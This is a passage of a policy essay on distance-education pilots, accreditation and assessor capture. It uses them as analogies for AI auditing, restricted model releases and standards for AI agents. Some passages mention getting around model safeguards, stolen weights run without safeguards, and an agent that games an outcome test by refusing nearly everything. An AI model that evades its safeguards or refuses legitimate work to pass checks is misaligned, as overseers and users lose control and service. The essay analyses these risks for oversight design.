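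All 15 received exemptions from the 50 percent limits, but only Western Governors needed one at the start. More participants joined in 2001 and 2003. By 2005 the program had 24, and 12 of them depended on the exemption.

The department also waived rules about time for many participants, including one that required 12 hours of instruction a week in programs without ordinary semesters or quarters. An online student reads, writes and watches lectures in one continuous stretch, so nobody could say which hours were instruction and which were homework. In November 2002 the department replaced the 12-hour rule for all colleges, partly because of what it had learned from the pilot. The pilot was good at finding rules that made no sense for online programs.

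The demonstration program was much worse at measuring whether students were better off. Participants reported enrollments, student characteristics, satisfaction and retention (the share of students who stayed enrolled). In the U.S. Department of Education's *Second Report to Congress on the Distance Education Demonstration Program* (2003), the median retention rate in bachelor's programs after two years was 56 percent for distance students and 66 percent for campus students. After three years, the gap had shrunk to two percentage points. In graduate programs, distance students had higher retention than campus students.

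Two years later, the U.S. Department of Education's *Third Report to Congress on the Distance Education Demonstration Program* (2005) effectively withdrew these comparisons, calling the data "too inconsistent" to support any conclusion about retention or completion. Some colleges did not count students until they had finished one to three courses, which excluded many early dropouts.

The remaining evidence was loan default rates. Of 41 institutions, 26 had rates below the average for their type of college, and the department saw no sign that distance education made defaults more likely. But the rates included campus students, and they covered only borrowers who had begun repaying by fall 2002, before much of the enrollment growth.

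### What the department concluded, and who objected

The 2003 report said the department had found "no evidence" that the waivers had caused problems. The 2005 report recommended abolishing the 50 percent limits for both online and correspondence teaching, at an estimated cost of $697 million over ten years. It argued that the risk to federal money depended more on a college's integrity than on how it taught.

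The department's program had one clear failure. Masters Institute, a for-profit college in California, passed the same screening as the other participants. It grew from 235 distance students to 1,274 in its first year in the program, and the department then removed it for violating federal aid rules.

GAO's *Distance Education* (2004), a study by Congress's audit agency, gives more reason for caution. The department's own monitoring had found problems at 15 of the 21 participants then remaining, most commonly poor systems for tracking students' progress and withdrawals. A college that does not know a student has left may keep aid it should return, so these failings were more than clerical. GAO rated the risk of fraud as low if the department kept granting waivers and monitoring the colleges that received them, and as medium to high if Congress abolished the limits without new controls.

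A 2004 audit by the department's inspector general found unsupported, incomplete and inaccurate statements in the second report. The same office's *Management Controls for Distance Education at State Agencies and Accrediting Agencies* (2000) had reported that half of state education agencies still considered the limits a safeguard, as New America notes.

### Repeal and growth

Congress acted before it had good data. The House took up a bill on the subject, the *Internet Equity and Education Act of 2001*, in the pilot's third year, according to the Congressional Record. After the 2005 report, the department and Republican leaders pressed for repeal, while many higher education lobbyists opposed it, according to Inside Higher Ed. President Bush signed the repeal in February 2006 as part of a budget law.

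Congress was more careful than the department in that it lifted the limits only for online teaching. The limits on correspondence teaching still applied in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Institutional Eligibility for Participation in Title IV Student Financial Aid Programs* (2019). A great deal of money therefore depended on whether a course was online education or just correspondence by email. Auditors later classified many courses at Western Governors University as correspondence and recommended that the university repay more than $700 million, though the department reversed the finding, according to *Defining "Distance Education" in Policy*, by Kerensky, Poulin and Davis.

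New America describes an "explosion" in online enrollment after the repeal. It reports that fewer than 50,000 students nationwide studied entirely online in 2003, and that 11 for-profit companies alone had 435,000 by the start of the 2008–09 school year. The 2003 figure is hard to believe, because five for-profit universities in the pilot reported about 240,000 students in distance programs in 2003–04, and different definitions are unlikely to explain so large a gap. About four-fifths of those students were at Phoenix, which the cap had not stopped. Online enrollment grew after 2006, but much of the boom was under way before the repeal, and some of the later growth would have happened without it.

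Oversight became harder as enrollment grew. A later GAO report relayed the inspector general's concerns about whether colleges could verify who their online students were and whether those students were doing any academic work. The pilot never properly measured outcomes, so it doesn't show how well the students fared.

### Did the pilot justify the repeal?

Colleges that join a pilot may be sounder than those that enter after it ends. The department had screened the participants' finances and chosen them from a larger group of volunteers, all of whom knew that Congress would read about the results. Correspondence schools were not eligible for the pilot, yet the department recommended lifting the 50 percent limits for them too.

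Still, the pilot's failure to measure the right things was probably a worse flaw than its selection of colleges. Its participants included Phoenix, Kaplan, Capella, Walden and American InterContinental University, the sort of large for-profit colleges that grew fastest. American InterContinental went from 30 distance students to 15,000 in three years. In January 2005 the television program *60 Minutes* broadcast a damaging report on its parent company, Career Education Corporation. Three months later the department cited enrollment growth across the pilot as evidence of wider access.

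The participants also got an unusual amount of help. Department staff visited each one at least once in the first 18 months, answered their questions and held four national meetings. Participants told GAO that the attention had improved their compliance. In 2001, the department monitored fewer than 200 of the more than 6,000 schools in the aid programs. Congress then allowed online education without the close supervision under which the pilot had tested it.

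The department had 39 eligible applicants for 15 places, so it could have chosen participants by lottery and followed the other 24 as a comparison group. The groups would have been small, and the legal requirement for a diverse mix of participants would have complicated the lottery. The lottery would also have had to favor colleges close to the limits, since an exemption cannot have much effect on a college that does not need it. But Congress would have learned more from even a rough comparison than from several years of enrollment tables.

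### Admission without a pilot in 2020

On March 5, 2020, as the pandemic spread, the U.S. Department of Education let colleges move students online without its usual approval. It also let accreditors skip their own reviews of distance education for those colleges. The permission was temporary, but the department extended it several times, and it lapsed in 2023.

Refusing the waivers would have meant stopping classes, so the department was right to grant them. But they mattered most to the colleges with the least online experience, because experienced colleges already had approval.

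The emergency move online in spring 2020 also did not supply the evidence that the earlier pilot had missed. Nearly every college took part, which removed the problem of selection but left no comparison group. Instructors had days to prepare, students were dealing with illness and lost jobs, and many colleges relaxed their grading. Poor results from that spring are therefore weak evidence about a carefully built online degree, and good results may only reflect lenient grading.

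AI regulators could face a similar emergency, for example if criminals obtained a powerful hacking model and defenders needed one that nobody had finished testing. Permission to use it should expire on a fixed date, so that someone has to justify each extension.

### Sandboxes and restricted release

In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. The EU AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes for AI. The company and the regulator agree on a plan, and at the end the regulator writes a report that the company can use as evidence that its system complies with the act. A company that follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines, but it remains liable for damage to others.

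This is a reasonable way to judge the system in the sandbox. It is a weaker basis for relaxing the rules for every similar system, which is the step Congress took in 2006. A start-up with months of free advice from its regulator may comply very well, but its success does not show how a competitor would do without it.

Developers can also run something like a pilot themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. They received it through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

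How participants were selected matters far more here than it did for the colleges. The department's pilot included the kind of company that later caused concern, but Anthropic chose organizations that wanted to defend their own software and deliberately kept the model from people who might want to attack someone else's. Those partners' good behavior is therefore almost no evidence of how the public will use Fable 5.

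In Anthropic's favor, the restricted release had a purpose that did not depend on any such inference. It gave defenders time to fix their software before attackers had a comparable tool. That head start was bound to be short. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026), an outside review of the public evidence, put the model's ability to exploit software flaws about seven months ahead of trend, so a pilot as long as the one for colleges would have been useless.

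Anthropic also added a control when it widened access, whereas Congress removed the cap and left most colleges without the pilot's close supervision. But the case for releasing Fable 5 then depends heavily on the new safeguards, and two months of trusted partners using Mythos Preview could not show whether those safeguards work. To find out, outsiders need to try hard to get around them, and someone needs to count how often they succeed. The partners could more usefully compare what they found using Mythos Preview with what they found using their usual tools. That could answer a question Epoch AI left open, whether the model gives much practical help in finding flaws.

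Anthropic chose the participants and decided when to move to general release. The Department of Education had a stake in its pilot too, but it had to report to Congress, and GAO could read its monitoring files. An AI auditor should have similar access to the records of a restricted release before the developer releases the model generally.

### What a pilot has to record

Those records need to cover at least the following:

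- Who applied, who got in and why. If there are more suitable applicants than places, a lottery provides a comparison group at little cost.
- Which participants actually used the exemption or the new capability, with their results kept separate. Fourteen of the first 15 college participants would have blurred any effect.
- How much supervision and advice each participant received, in staff hours, so that a regulator can judge whether it could do the same for everyone.
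- A few outcomes that everyone defines in the same way before the pilot starts. For an AI agent these might include unauthorized actions, successful attempts to bypass its safeguards, and harm to people who were not using it.
- Every problem found, including those that participants quickly fixed. "No evidence" of harm meant much less once GAO had reported problems at 15 of 21 participants.
- Any difference between what the pilot tested and what the public will get, whether in the model, its safeguards or its users.
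- The results that would delay or stop wider use, written down before anyone has seen the data.

Even a good record in the pilot will leave some doubt about the people and companies that stayed out of it, so expanding in steps is safer. One Senate proposal would have lifted the limits only for colleges whose loan default rates had stayed at or below 10 percent for three years. A developer could similarly add users, or widen the range of actions an agent may take, only after the previous step had produced acceptable results. Monitoring has to grow at the same pace, or the developer will learn less from the later steps than from the first.

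## Writing standards for the new mode

Most accreditation standards described a campus. Accreditors asked how many professors a college employed, whether its library was adequate and how many hours students spent in class. Once colleges could teach entire degrees online, accreditors had to work out what each requirement was for and what would serve the same purpose for a student at home in another state.

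Standards differ in what they measure. An input standard covers what a college has, such as qualified faculty. A process standard covers what it does, such as how quickly instructors return essays. An outcome standard covers what happens to its students, such as how many graduate or pass a licensing exam.

### Translating the campus

| Campus requirement | Its purpose | Online version | How the online version can fail |
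|---|---|---|---|
| A library | Students find and use good sources | Digital collections and a librarian students can reach | The college pays for databases that nobody opens |
| Scheduled class hours | Students do enough work to earn credit | An estimate of time spent on lectures, reading and assignments | The estimate is too generous |
| Full-time faculty | Experts teach and control the curriculum | Qualified instructors with training in online teaching | An expert's name is on the syllabus, but students never hear from the expert |
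| Students in the room | The person who enrolled does the work | Identity checks, such as a secure login | A friend has the password |

Some requirements designed for campus universities did not suit online ones. When Jones International University won accreditation in 1999, the American Association of University Professors protested, partly because the university had so few full-time faculty. How serious that complaint was depended on whether part-time experts could also keep a curriculum sound, which counting the faculty could not show.

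The Department of Education's 2026 proposal still let accreditors judge distance education without separate standards, according to a memo by the consulting firm Penn Hill Group, *Department of Education, Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization (AIM)* (2026). The large traditional accreditors have generally kept one set of standards and added guidance about online programs. The Distance Education Accrediting Commission, successor to the National Home Study Council, built its standards around distance teaching.

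If a single standard covers both campus and online courses, a college can't excuse weak online results by citing more lenient rules, and nobody has to argue about how to classify a course with eight online weeks and two campus weekends. But general wording lets a college respond with evidence about its campus. For example, if the standard calls for adequate library resources, the college can describe a campus library that its online students will never visit.

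The best arrangement is probably a single statement of purpose for all modes, with separate questions and evidence for each mode. An AI assurance scheme could require every system to stay within the authority its user gave it. Assessors would check what private information a chatbot reveals, and what an agent buys, deletes or sends.

### American InterContinental University and the credit hour

A student's federal aid depends partly on how many credits the student is taking. A college that attaches more credits to the same course can therefore collect more aid without teaching anything more.

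The traditional check on this was the Carnegie formula, in which one credit stands for an hour in class and two hours of study each week. Tighe (2010), the Department of Education's inspector general, told Congress in *Statement of Kathleen S. Tighe* that a full-time student's load under the formula was 36 hours a week. Over a minimum academic year of 30 weeks, that makes 1,080 hours for 24 credits, or 45 hours a credit.

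A three-credit course should then take about 135 hours, or 27 hours a week if the college compresses it into five weeks. If the college calls the same course six credits, the formula implies 54 hours a week, which few students with jobs could manage. The formula is a poor measure of learning, but a reviewer can use it to find courses that carry too many credits.

The 12-hour rule was based on this reasoning. Its replacement required only one day of regularly scheduled instruction a week, and the department did not define instruction or say how much of it that day had to include.

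Tighe's office then examined four accreditors in 2002 and 2003. The two national accreditors defined a credit in hours of instruction and set minimum rates for graduation, job placement and licensing, though both overstated the rates in their calculations. The two regional accreditors had no definition of a credit and let colleges set their own standards for student achievement. The office asked Congress to define a credit hour in law, without success.

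A few years later the office looked at the three largest regional accreditors, which covered 2,222 institutions and more than $60 billion in federal aid. None defined a credit. Two, the Higher Learning Commission and Middle States, told the inspectors that learning outcomes mattered more than credit hours, but neither had set a minimum for outcomes. A college could therefore defend thin courses by citing outcomes that nobody had specified.

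The inspectors found that the Higher Learning Commission had granted initial accreditation to American InterContinental University, the for-profit institution that had grown so fast in the federal pilot. The commission did so even though it had found the university's policy on awarding credit "egregious" and not in students' best interest.

In December 2009 the inspector general's office sent the department an alert memorandum questioning whether the commission was a reliable judge of quality. *What Got the ED Dept. So Mad About American InterContinental University* (2010), a think tank article reposted on the blog Big Education Ape, reports that the public version had whole pages blacked out. So other colleges couldn't learn from it exactly what to avoid.

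The department investigated and concluded that the case was not isolated. It offered the commission a choice between a corrective plan and formal action against its recognition, and the commission accepted the plan in May 2010.

An accreditor can reasonably admit a college with a known fault, because membership gives the accreditor power to demand a correction. But it needs to attach a condition and a deadline. According to Tighe, the commission had decided that the university's practices met its standards "without limitation."

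The House Education and Labor Committee held a hearing on credit hours that June, and the department proposed a federal definition at almost the same time. Under the version that took effect in July 2011, a credit had to reasonably approximate one hour of class and two hours of outside work a week for about fifteen weeks, or an equivalent amount of other work. Many colleges saw this as federal intrusion. The House voted to repeal the definition in 2012, but the repeal never became law.

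Online courses mostly rely on the "equivalent" part, which gives course designers a lot of discretion. A designer whose course falls short of 135 hours can budget 40 hours for a 60-page reading packet, and nobody will object unless a reviewer checks the packet.

### Western Governors University and "regular and substantive interaction"

Hours were an especially poor measure for Western Governors University. Its students advance by passing assessments, so someone who already knows the material can finish a course quickly. The university also divides a professor's job, so that one employee follows a student's progress, another answers questions about the subject and a third grades the work.

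In 2008 Congress required distance education to "support regular and substantive interaction between the students and the instructor." A course that lacked such interaction counted as correspondence, and the 50 percent limit on correspondence students still applied.

Mason, writing with the law firm Hogan Lovells, summarized the auditors' test in three words: instructor, regular, substantive. Students had to interact with someone who taught the subject, so employees who only followed students' progress did not count. The interaction also had to recur during the course, and it had to concern the content, which excluded automatically graded quizzes.

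*Western Governors University Was Not Eligible to Participate in the Title IV Programs* (2017) reports the results of an audit by the U.S. Department of Education Office of Inspector General. The auditors read the design materials for the 102 courses that students needed to complete the university's three largest programs, and classified 69 as correspondence courses. According to the materials, 32 of those 69 courses included no substantive interactions with an instructor, 27 included one, and 10 included two.

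A student who took even one of these courses counted as a correspondence student. In 2013–14, at least 37,899 of the university's 61,180 regular students, or 62 percent, took one. If about 7,300 fewer had, the university would have stayed under the limit and owed nothing on this finding. The auditors recommended that it return the $712,670,616 in Title IV money it had received over the following two years, plus anything it had received since.

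The university replied that all its courses were distance education and that its model improved quality and access. The auditors answered that they had assessed compliance, not quality or access. That limit was proper for an eligibility audit, but it meant that a $713 million dispute about teaching did not depend on whether students had learned nursing or accounting.

The university's accreditor had read the same law differently and treated every program as distance education. When the audit appeared, WCET pointed out that the recommendation depended on the inspector general's interpretation of the phrase.

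In January 2019 the department declined to collect the money. Education Next's *In the News* says the department would not find the university out of compliance, and quotes reporting that few had expected the Trump administration to follow the auditors. Officials told the Associated Press (2019) that federal guidance had been unclear during the period. Politics may have made the decision easier, but the official reason was good, since Congress had attached a very large penalty to a phrase it had not defined.

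The department's own definition of regular and substantive interaction took effect in July 2021. Substantive interaction must include at least two activities from a list that covers direct instruction, feedback on coursework, answers to questions about content and group discussion. For the interaction to count as regular, the college must offer predictable, scheduled opportunities for contact and have an instructor monitor students and step in when they need help.

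This is much clearer, though a college can still meet it by offering a weekly video call that nobody joins. AI rules often call for "meaningful human oversight," and a licensing body that used that phrase in a standard without defining it could expect a similar fight. It should also avoid a penalty that jumps from zero to the full amount at 50 percent.

Evidence of student outcomes would have helped in both disputes. American InterContinental could have tried to show that students in its high-credit courses learned correspondingly more, and Western Governors could have shown how its graduates performed on licensing exams. But neither American InterContinental's accreditor nor Western Governors' auditors had a minimum result to compare with such evidence.

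### What accreditors must measure from 2027

The U.S. Department of Education complains that accreditors have held colleges to perfunctory requirements, such as the number of books in a library. Its 2026 rule puts more weight on results. In the terms proposed in the Federal Register in August, accreditors must review student achievement for the college and for each program by assessing

- results on licensing or certification exams, where they apply,
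- retention, completion or graduation rates, including, as appropriate, whether grades reflect learning,
- employment and further study after graduation,
- scores on admission tests for higher degrees, where available, and
- educational and economic returns relative to the total cost of attendance.

Earnings figures must come from the department's own calculations, state wage records or another reliable source, so they should be harder to invent than a college's job placement reports.

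The review has to include "minimum expectations," and Third Way's *Negotiators Reach Consensus on Accreditation Reform* called the student achievement language robust. But the rule does not specify the minimums, because Congress has barred the department from setting them. Accreditors apply the list as appropriate to their own standards, which can still vary with a college's mission. An accreditor could write a minimum graduation rate of 15 percent into its standards, and the department would have little basis to object.

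A separate rule does set a numerical threshold, based on graduates' earnings. An undergraduate program must show that its graduates earn more than an average high school graduate, and a graduate program must show that its graduates earn more than an average bachelor's degree holder, according to AACRAO's *ED Issues Final STATS and Earnings Accountability Rule* (2026), a summary by the association of college registrars. A program that fails in two of three consecutive years loses access to federal student loans. Most of the rule takes effect on July 1, 2027, according to the Federal Register's *Accountability in Higher Education and Access Through Demand-Driven Workforce Pell* (2026).

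The accreditation rule also bars accreditors from categorically refusing a degree that takes less time than usual if its students do about as well academically and at work. But a new short degree needs approval before it has any graduates whose results could be used as evidence.

Blake reported that Nicholas Kent also said the rule would move accreditors away from procedural requirements, but the rule adds quite a few. Accreditors will have to check for written faculty evaluation policies, review whether a college weighs costs against benefits, and adopt a policy that promotes intellectual diversity. These requirements may be worthwhile, but a college can satisfy most of them with paperwork alone.

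### When results depend on who enrolls

Colleges that admit nearly everyone have a strong objection to outcome standards, which is that results depend heavily on the students.

Suppose two colleges teach equally well. Each graduates 80 percent of its well-prepared students and 40 percent of its poorly prepared ones. If nine in ten students at the first college are well prepared, its graduation rate is 76 percent. If three in ten are well prepared at the second, its rate is 52 percent. If the second college then improves, and graduates 85 percent of its well-prepared students and 50 percent of the others, its rate rises to about 60 percent. It now graduates a larger share of both groups than the first college does, but its overall rate is still much lower.

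A college under pressure to raise its rate can also stop admitting people who might fail, which is easier than improving its teaching. This would affect online programs more than most, since they enroll many adults with jobs and children.

One reply is to compare each college with others that enroll similar students. This is fairer, but it depends on measuring the right differences, and motivation is hard to measure. It can also turn low expectations into policy, because if every college serving poor students does badly, each will look normal next to the others.

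Another reply is to set a low minimum standard and leave the rest to judgment. The earnings test does this by comparing graduates with people who never went to college. Local wages and the choice of occupation will still affect the result, so a program that trains child care workers may fail even if it teaches them well.

The most persuasive reply is that someone deciding whether to borrow $30,000 needs to know how often people like them finish, whoever is to blame when they don't. A college may deserve sympathy for a 12 percent graduation rate, but that doesn't entitle it to keep enrolling students who borrow to attend. This is a reason to set a minimum graduation rate and to publish results separately for different groups of students, but not to rank colleges by raw graduation rates.

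AI systems have a similar problem. An agent that only accountants use will probably cause fewer incidents than one open to everybody, even if it is no safer. But an assessor can give both agents the same tasks, several thousand times if necessary, whereas an accreditor can't send the same student to two colleges. Outcome standards are therefore more practical for AI than for colleges, at least for harms that appear during a test.

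### College, program or contractor

A standard also needs a defined scope. Many universities hire an online program manager, a company that recruits students, builds courses and supports instructors, often for half the tuition or more. GAO reported that at least 550 colleges were working with such companies in 2021. The accreditor assesses the university, which awards the degree.

Accreditors do see some of these contracts. If an unaccredited company provides more than a quarter of a program, the accreditor has to approve the arrangement, and the company's share must stay below half. But these limits concern teaching, and a program manager may do most of its work in recruiting.

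A company that takes a share of tuition earns more with every student it signs up. Federal law forbids paying recruiters by the number of students they enroll, but 2011 guidance allows tuition sharing when the company provides recruiting as part of a larger bundle of services. An accreditor that reviews ten universities one at a time could find all ten contracts acceptable and miss that one company's recruiters had used the same misleading script for all ten universities.

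AI products have similar layers. A hospital's chatbot may run on a model from an outside supplier, and the same model may be inside hundreds of other products.

| Colleges | AI | What an assessor can miss by looking only here |
|---|---|---|
| College | Organization that develops or runs the system | One bad program or system in a generally sound institution |
| Degree program | System, meaning a model with its instructions, filters and tools | Problems in the organization's other programs or systems |
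| Online program manager | Model supplied to many products | What each college or product builder adds or removes |

Brundage and colleagues argue that the whole company is the most important level for AI auditors to assess. They warn of "abstraction errors," in which an auditor assesses one part correctly but misjudges the company's overall risk. An auditor might approve a well-controlled public chatbot while the company's staff use an internal model with far broader permissions. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm when used in software that chains many steps together. A company may also secure its public service but leave its model files poorly protected, so that a thief could copy them and run the model without any of the safeguards.

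Their remaining example is configuration drift, where the company loosens a filter or adds a tool, so the audited version no longer matches the one in use. Someone then has to decide which changes need another review.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models and systems, computing hardware, and governance together. Examining hardware helps because unexplained computing use can reveal a large training run or an internal deployment that nobody mentioned to the auditor.

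The argument is convincing but incomplete, because accreditors' decades of experience assessing whole institutions show the reverse error. A university can deserve its accreditation while one of its online master's programs leaves students with debts they can't repay. Students choose a program, and they reasonably assume that the university's accreditation applies to it. A certificate for an AI company would mislead hospital managers in the same way if they took it as approval of the chatbot they were buying.

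Company-wide audits are also slow. Brundage and colleagues estimate a few weeks for a basic audit of one system and months for one that also covers company practices. A sensible scheme would audit the company periodically, test each important system separately, and record on every certificate which of the two was done. Models that many products share should have their own tests, because one fault can affect all of those products.

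### Management systems and tests of behavior

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for a company's AI management system. To earn a certificate, a company has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, set objectives, audit itself and have senior managers review the results.

Within that framework, the company chooses its own objectives and decides how much risk to accept. The standard sets no maximum rate at which a model may, for example, give working instructions for a cyberattack. In this it resembles the regional accreditors that let colleges define student achievement for themselves. A company could document a serious risk thoroughly, have the right executive accept it, and still qualify for certification.

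A test of behavior is much harder to satisfy with paperwork. The assessor gives the system tasks, counts what it does and compares the count with a limit. But the result applies only to one version under one set of conditions, and only to the faults somebody thought to test for. It won't show that the company has no one on call at weekends, or that a product manager can overrule the safety team.

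Management standards are therefore most useful for practices that have to persist between tests. A certifier could ask for every behavior test from the past year that came out badly and trace what the company did about each one. If the company released the model unchanged every time, its management system has little effect, even if the manual is complete.

### One standard for an AI agent, written three ways

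The standard in this example is meant to ensure that an agent spends money, deletes files and sends messages only with its user's authority. Each possible draft below is listed with a way to meet it and still defeat that purpose.

| Form | Draft standard | How to comply and still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The developer provides controls that can block payments, deletions and outgoing messages, and employs trained staff to review the agent's logs | Ship the agent with every permission switched on, and give two reviewers forty million log entries |
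| Process | Before each payment, deletion or outgoing message, the agent describes the action and waits for the user's approval | Ask for approval fifty times an hour, until the user stops reading |
| Outcome | In 3,000 varied tasks that the developer has not seen, the agent makes no unauthorized payment, deletion or outgoing message | Build an agent that refuses nearly everything |

The input draft repeats the library problem, because a control can exist without being used. A better version would require the controls to be on by default and set a minimum share of logs for staff to review. Even then, meeting the standard would show only that the developer had the means to prevent harm.

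The process draft is closer to the interaction rule in the Western Governors case. It counts approvals, but an approval matters only if the user understood the request. An agent could ask permission to "tidy the project folder" and then delete half of it. The standard could require the agent to name the affected files and to ask only about actions that are damaging or hard to reverse. Users would then see fewer requests and have more reason to read each one.

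The outcome draft also needs a minimum completion rate, such as 80 percent of the tasks that a careful human assistant could finish, because otherwise an agent that does nothing would pass. It also needs a reason for requiring 3,000 tasks. If an agent makes an unauthorized move in one task out of every 1,000, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tasks is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 5 percent when *n* is 3,000. A clean result is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below one in 1,000 on tasks like those in the test.

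For a widely used agent, one unauthorized action per 1,000 tasks may be far too many. At a million tasks a day, that would mean a thousand unauthorized actions daily. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million tasks with no unauthorized actions, and the developer would want to change the agent long before the assessor had finished.

The right form therefore depends on how bad a single failure would be. For a $20 purchase that the user can return, the test result may be enough. For wiping a company's backups, the standard should also require approval from a second person, even though some approvers will click "yes" without reading.

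## Paying, choosing and governing the assessor

A limit on unauthorized payments in 3,000 tasks depends on the judgment of the person who counts them. If that person's employer needs the developer's business, they will tend to count doubtful payments as authorized. An assessor is captured when it serves the interests of those it assesses. Capture rarely requires a bribe, because people give the benefit of the doubt to clients who pay them, colleagues they know and customers who might leave.

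### Dues, colleagues and the exit

Colleges fund the accreditors that oversee them, mostly through dues and review fees. *Title IV Accreditation* (2026), a report by Veterans Education Success, a nonprofit that helps veterans use their education benefits, describes accreditors as clubs that their members fund and govern. An accreditor that expels a college loses that college's dues and may have to defend a lawsuit.

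But an accreditor loses little money by expelling a single college. NECHE's predecessor had about 240 members, so if all had paid the same, expelling one would have cost it 0.4 percent of its dues. Expelling the tenth of its members that failed a stricter standard would have cost it 10 percent. Dependence on dues is therefore likely to distort an accreditor's standards for all colleges more than its decisions about any one of them.

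Colleges also supply the staff who fill the visiting teams and most seats on the commissions that vote on accreditation. These reviewers have the advantage of knowing where a weak college hides its problems, but a dean who reviews a neighboring college this year may be reviewed by someone from that college in a few years. In the two decades before 1992, some accreditors were formally divisions of the colleges' lobbying associations. Congress banned that arrangement but let college executives sit on accrediting boards as individuals, which Veterans Education Success argues largely defeated the reform.

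Finally, a college can leave for another accreditor. Few have done so, but an accreditor that fears losing members may be lenient with them before any of them threatens to leave.

### Existing safeguards and the 2026 changes

Federal rules reserve at least one seat in seven on an accreditor's decision-making body for representatives of the public. These seats cannot go to anyone who works for, owns or advises a college that the accreditor approves, or to that person's spouse, parents, children or siblings. A commission of 21 can have as few as three public members, and the other 18 can outvote them. Their main value may be that their presence makes it harder for other members to quietly do a colleague a favor.

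Accreditors must also have guidelines on conflicts of interest, set their own budgets, and collect dues separately from any related trade association. The 2026 rule keeps the one-in-seven minimum but changes much of what surrounds it. Penn Hill Group compared the existing rules with the August proposal:

| Subject | Until July 2027 | From July 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing accreditors | The college needs the Secretary's prior approval and a reasonable cause, and usually can't move within two years of probation or a similar sanction | The college can move unless the Secretary finds that it is evading oversight, misrepresenting something or undermining the integrity of Title IV |
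| Peer review | Accreditors must use it | Accreditors may use it |
| Experts on boards and visiting teams | Federal rules specify the types, such as academics and administrators | Accreditors choose the mix |
| Related trade associations | Accreditors can share staff and offices at a fair price, and some can get waivers | Accreditors can't share staff, equipment or a building, with an extra year to comply |

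The separation from trade associations mostly affects accreditors of individual programs. *New Rule Changes the Future of Programmatic Accreditation* (Blake, 2026) reports that the American Veterinary Medical Association and its accrediting council plan to become separate entities, as do the Association of Theological Schools and its commission. These accreditors will be more independent of their professions but will have to pay for their own offices and staff. If they raise the money through higher fees, they will depend more on the programs they assess.

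Colleges used to have to persuade the Secretary that they had a good reason to switch accreditors, but under the new rule the Secretary must find that the reason is improper. A college on probation can say that it prefers another accreditor's mission, and it is hard to prove that the college is evading the sanction unless someone has admitted it in writing. The college could also keep its accreditor and add a second, since a sanction will no longer by itself make that request unreasonable.

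More colleges are about to switch accreditors. *College Accreditation Rule Finalized* (Henderson, 2026) reports that several states, including Georgia, North Carolina and Texas, plan to move their public universities to the Commission for Public Higher Education, a state-run accreditor that Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, supports. Most of these universities are not trying to escape a sanction. But state governments will run both the universities and the accreditor that reviews them, which combines the problem of colleges switching accreditors with the problem of who governs the accreditor.

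When a listed American company changes auditors, it must promptly disclose the change, report recent disagreements with the old auditor about its accounts, and file a letter in which the old auditor says whether it agrees with the company's disclosure. A college that changes accreditors under the new rule has 10 days to notify students, recent graduates and the public. They would learn more if they also received a letter from the old accreditor. For AI, a licensing body could require the same kind of letter when a developer changes auditors, and forbid the change while a serious finding is unresolved.

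### Competition, leniency and the charge of cartel

The Department of Education expects competition to improve accreditors. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, strongly endorsed the proposal on September 22 (FTC, 2026). The FTC has relevant expertise, but its endorsement isn't very independent because both agencies are part of the same administration.

Veterans Education Success instead predicts a "race to the bottom". It argues that every recognized institutional accreditor offers the same access to federal aid and none has much more prestige than another, so an accreditor can attract colleges only by asking less of them.

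The group's precedent is banking. Before 2011, American banks could choose among federal regulators that were funded by fees from the banks they supervised. In 2003 the head of one of these regulators, the Office of Thrift Supervision, posed for photographs with a chainsaw and a stack of regulations. Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, sought to move to that office's supervision in March 2007 and collapsed within a year. Two lenders it already supervised, IndyMac and Washington Mutual, failed in 2008. Congress abolished the office in 2010.

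Countrywide changed regulators to get more lenient supervision, but it had already made many of its bad loans by then, so its case doesn't show that leniency ruined it. IndyMac and Washington Mutual are better evidence that lenient supervision can ruin a bank, though banks with other regulators also got into serious trouble.

Supporters of the new rule complain instead that the existing accreditors act as a cartel and exclude newcomers. Bloomberg Government's *Education Department Rule Aims to Rid College Accreditors of DEI* (2026) reported that the department said in February it wanted to "break up the existing monopolies." The rule also states that recognition gives an accreditor no immunity from antitrust law. Blake found policy experts largely agreed that trade groups have too much influence over certain accreditors, which can make degrees longer and more expensive. They disagreed about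 whether the rule would help.

The cartel complaint implies that accreditors are too strict and the capture complaint that they are too lenient, but the two fit different accreditors. Practicing veterinarians may gain if fewer people can qualify as vets. A college gains little when a fellow member loses its federal aid, and it might be the next to lose it. Easier entry could therefore help where a profession controls the accreditor and do harm where colleges control access to Title IV.

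Veterans Education Success makes a similar distinction, but it overstates the point when it calls program accreditation "genuinely voluntary." In many professions, a student needs a degree from an accredited program to get a license.

The risk that AI developers choose lenient certifiers will grow as certificates gain legal value. While certification is optional, a developer may prefer a demanding certifier whose name impresses customers. If every licensed certifier can grant the same protection from lawsuits, developers have more reason to choose by price and convenience than they did before. Certifiers would then need a minimum standard that none of them could lower to win a client.

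### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

These arguments rest on incentives, and no experiment in college accreditation has tested them. The best experimental evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator.

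The court that designed the system anticipated the conflict of interest. An audit team could audit at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Proposals for AI assurance often include similar rules.

Third-party pollution audits did not work in Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. Taking and analyzing the required samples would have cost more than that at most plants, so some auditors were apparently reporting readings they had never taken. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

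The researchers worked with the regulator to try something else at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 at random for a new system in 2009 and 2010:

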